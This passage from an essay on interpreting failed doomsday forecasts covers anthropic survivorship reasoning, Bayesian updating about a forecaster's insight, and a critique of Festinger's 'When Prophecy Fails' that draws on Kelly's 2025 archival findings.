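| Planets with survivors after ten dates | 1,000 | 349 |
| Failures that survivors have counted | 10 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Chance that the next forecast is right | 0% | 10% |

Survivors on both kinds of planet have identical records, so they can't tell from the records which kind they live on. But fewer dangerous planets than safe ones have survivors. If all the planets have equal populations, a random survivor has a 74 per cent chance of living on a safe one, up from 50 per cent at the start. Bayes's rule gives the same answer if you ignore the selection effect.

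We have only one planet to observe and don't know which kind it is. Under the self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that there are many observers, the 74 per cent still holds and past survival is reassuring. Someone who instead takes their own survival for granted learns nothing from it. The selection effect is therefore only as strong as the case for this second way of reasoning, which is still disputed. Survivors can also look for disasters that killed many people but not everyone, which should be common in a world full of deadly hazards.

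None of this excuses failed forecasts of partial collapse. Suppose that ten forecasters each predict a disaster that would kill a quarter of the population, and that each has an even chance of being right. Among people who survive all ten dates, the chance of having seen no disaster is

(0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75))¹⁰ ≈ 0.4%

Even if ten forecasts of extinction each had an even chance of coming true, every survivor would have seen all ten fail. A partial collapse would leave survivors, so someone who has seen ten forecasts of one fail can be confident that the forecasters' odds were much worse than even.

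If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, as Ehrlich predicted, most of the world would have lived to record it. Many religious prophecies also promised that believers would live through the end, and a singularity would not necessarily kill anyone. The argument that a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it therefore applies to only a small part of taw's reference class.

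### Doubting the forecaster

A failed date is evidence about the person or method that produced it, but often only weak evidence about the danger. Suppose you think a forecaster has a 20 per cent chance of having real insight, in which case half of her dates are right. Otherwise she is guessing, and the event has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year she names.

| Dates that have failed | Chance that she has insight | Chance that her next date is right |
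|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 11% |
| 1 | 11% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

After ten failed predictions, you can ignore the forecaster. But the probability of the event she predicts has only fallen back to the 1 per cent you would have given it without her, and further failures won't lower it. In Aesop's fable, the villagers were right to stop believing the boy who cried wolf, but his lies weren't evidence that there were no wolves.

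The table assumes that you already know the yearly risk. If you don't, years without the event are also evidence about that risk, mostly against high values. Ten years without the event have a 90 per cent chance of happening if the risk is 1 per cent a year, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if it is 50 per cent a year. The passing of 13 November 2026 refuted a formula for population but provided no new evidence about the chance of nuclear war, which the formula never included.

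A failed forecast can also cast doubt on other forecasters who use the same method. The end of hyperbolic population growth is a reason to doubt a hyperbola fitted to AI progress, since extrapolating either curve assumes that a feedback loop will continue unchanged. It is a much weaker reason to doubt somebody who has studied how an AI system behaves and gives no date.

### When the date passes

If people became more confident whenever events proved them wrong, a forecaster's confidence after a failed date would be worthless as evidence. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter claimed to have observed something like this rise in confidence.

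Researchers studied a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed that extraterrestrials sent messages through her handwriting. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The researchers and their paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe. Followers went outside several times to meet saucers that did not come. Early on the 21st, Martin announced that, according to a new message, God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

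In the standard account, which Dawson (1999) summarises, a faithful core then tried harder to convert others. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when events contradict a belief they are committed to. Winning converts relieves the discomfort because more people then share the belief.

*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) argues from archival documents that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew it. Festinger's papers at the University of Michigan became available in early 2025, according to the history site Bunk. Kelly says the group was seeking converts well before the flood date. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, lost his university post shortly before 21 December after trying to convert student patients. When the flood didn't come, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting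 stopped.

Kelly also accuses the researchers of inventing psychic messages and interfering in a child welfare investigation. Riecken posed as a spiritual authority within the group and later admitted that he had "precipitated" the climax of the study. So even an accurate published account would describe a group that the researchers had helped to steer.

Most other studies did not find the pattern. A Pentecostal group studied in 1962 did not turn to recruiting after its predicted date passed. Jensen had fewer followers after a failed prediction, and they were less convinced. Two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed predictions harmed recruitment.

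*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) disputes the belief that religious groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Groups that survive are easier to study than groups that disappear, so retrospective studies include too many survivors. An influential 1985 review gave five examples of survival. Kelly reports that two of these groups fell apart immediately, another lost many members, and the fate of a fourth cannot be verified.

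The archival evidence is strongest on what happened in Martin's group. It can't establish how often such groups survive, and it doesn't refute cognitive dissonance, which psychologists have also tested in laboratories. One commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of Kelly's article, thought the article undermined itself, because it described Festinger's team acting as their theory says believers do, campaigning to spread the theory after their own prediction failed. But the theory concerns people who sincerely keep a belief, and if the researchers knew their account was false, as Kelly claims, they were deceiving others.

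Leaders and followers may also react differently. Jensen kept setting dates while his group declined, and von Foerster defended his formula against its critics while it still matched the population. People who give up after a failure tend to stop making predictions, so the public hears mostly from those who carry on. Their persistence doesn't show that failure usually strengthens belief.
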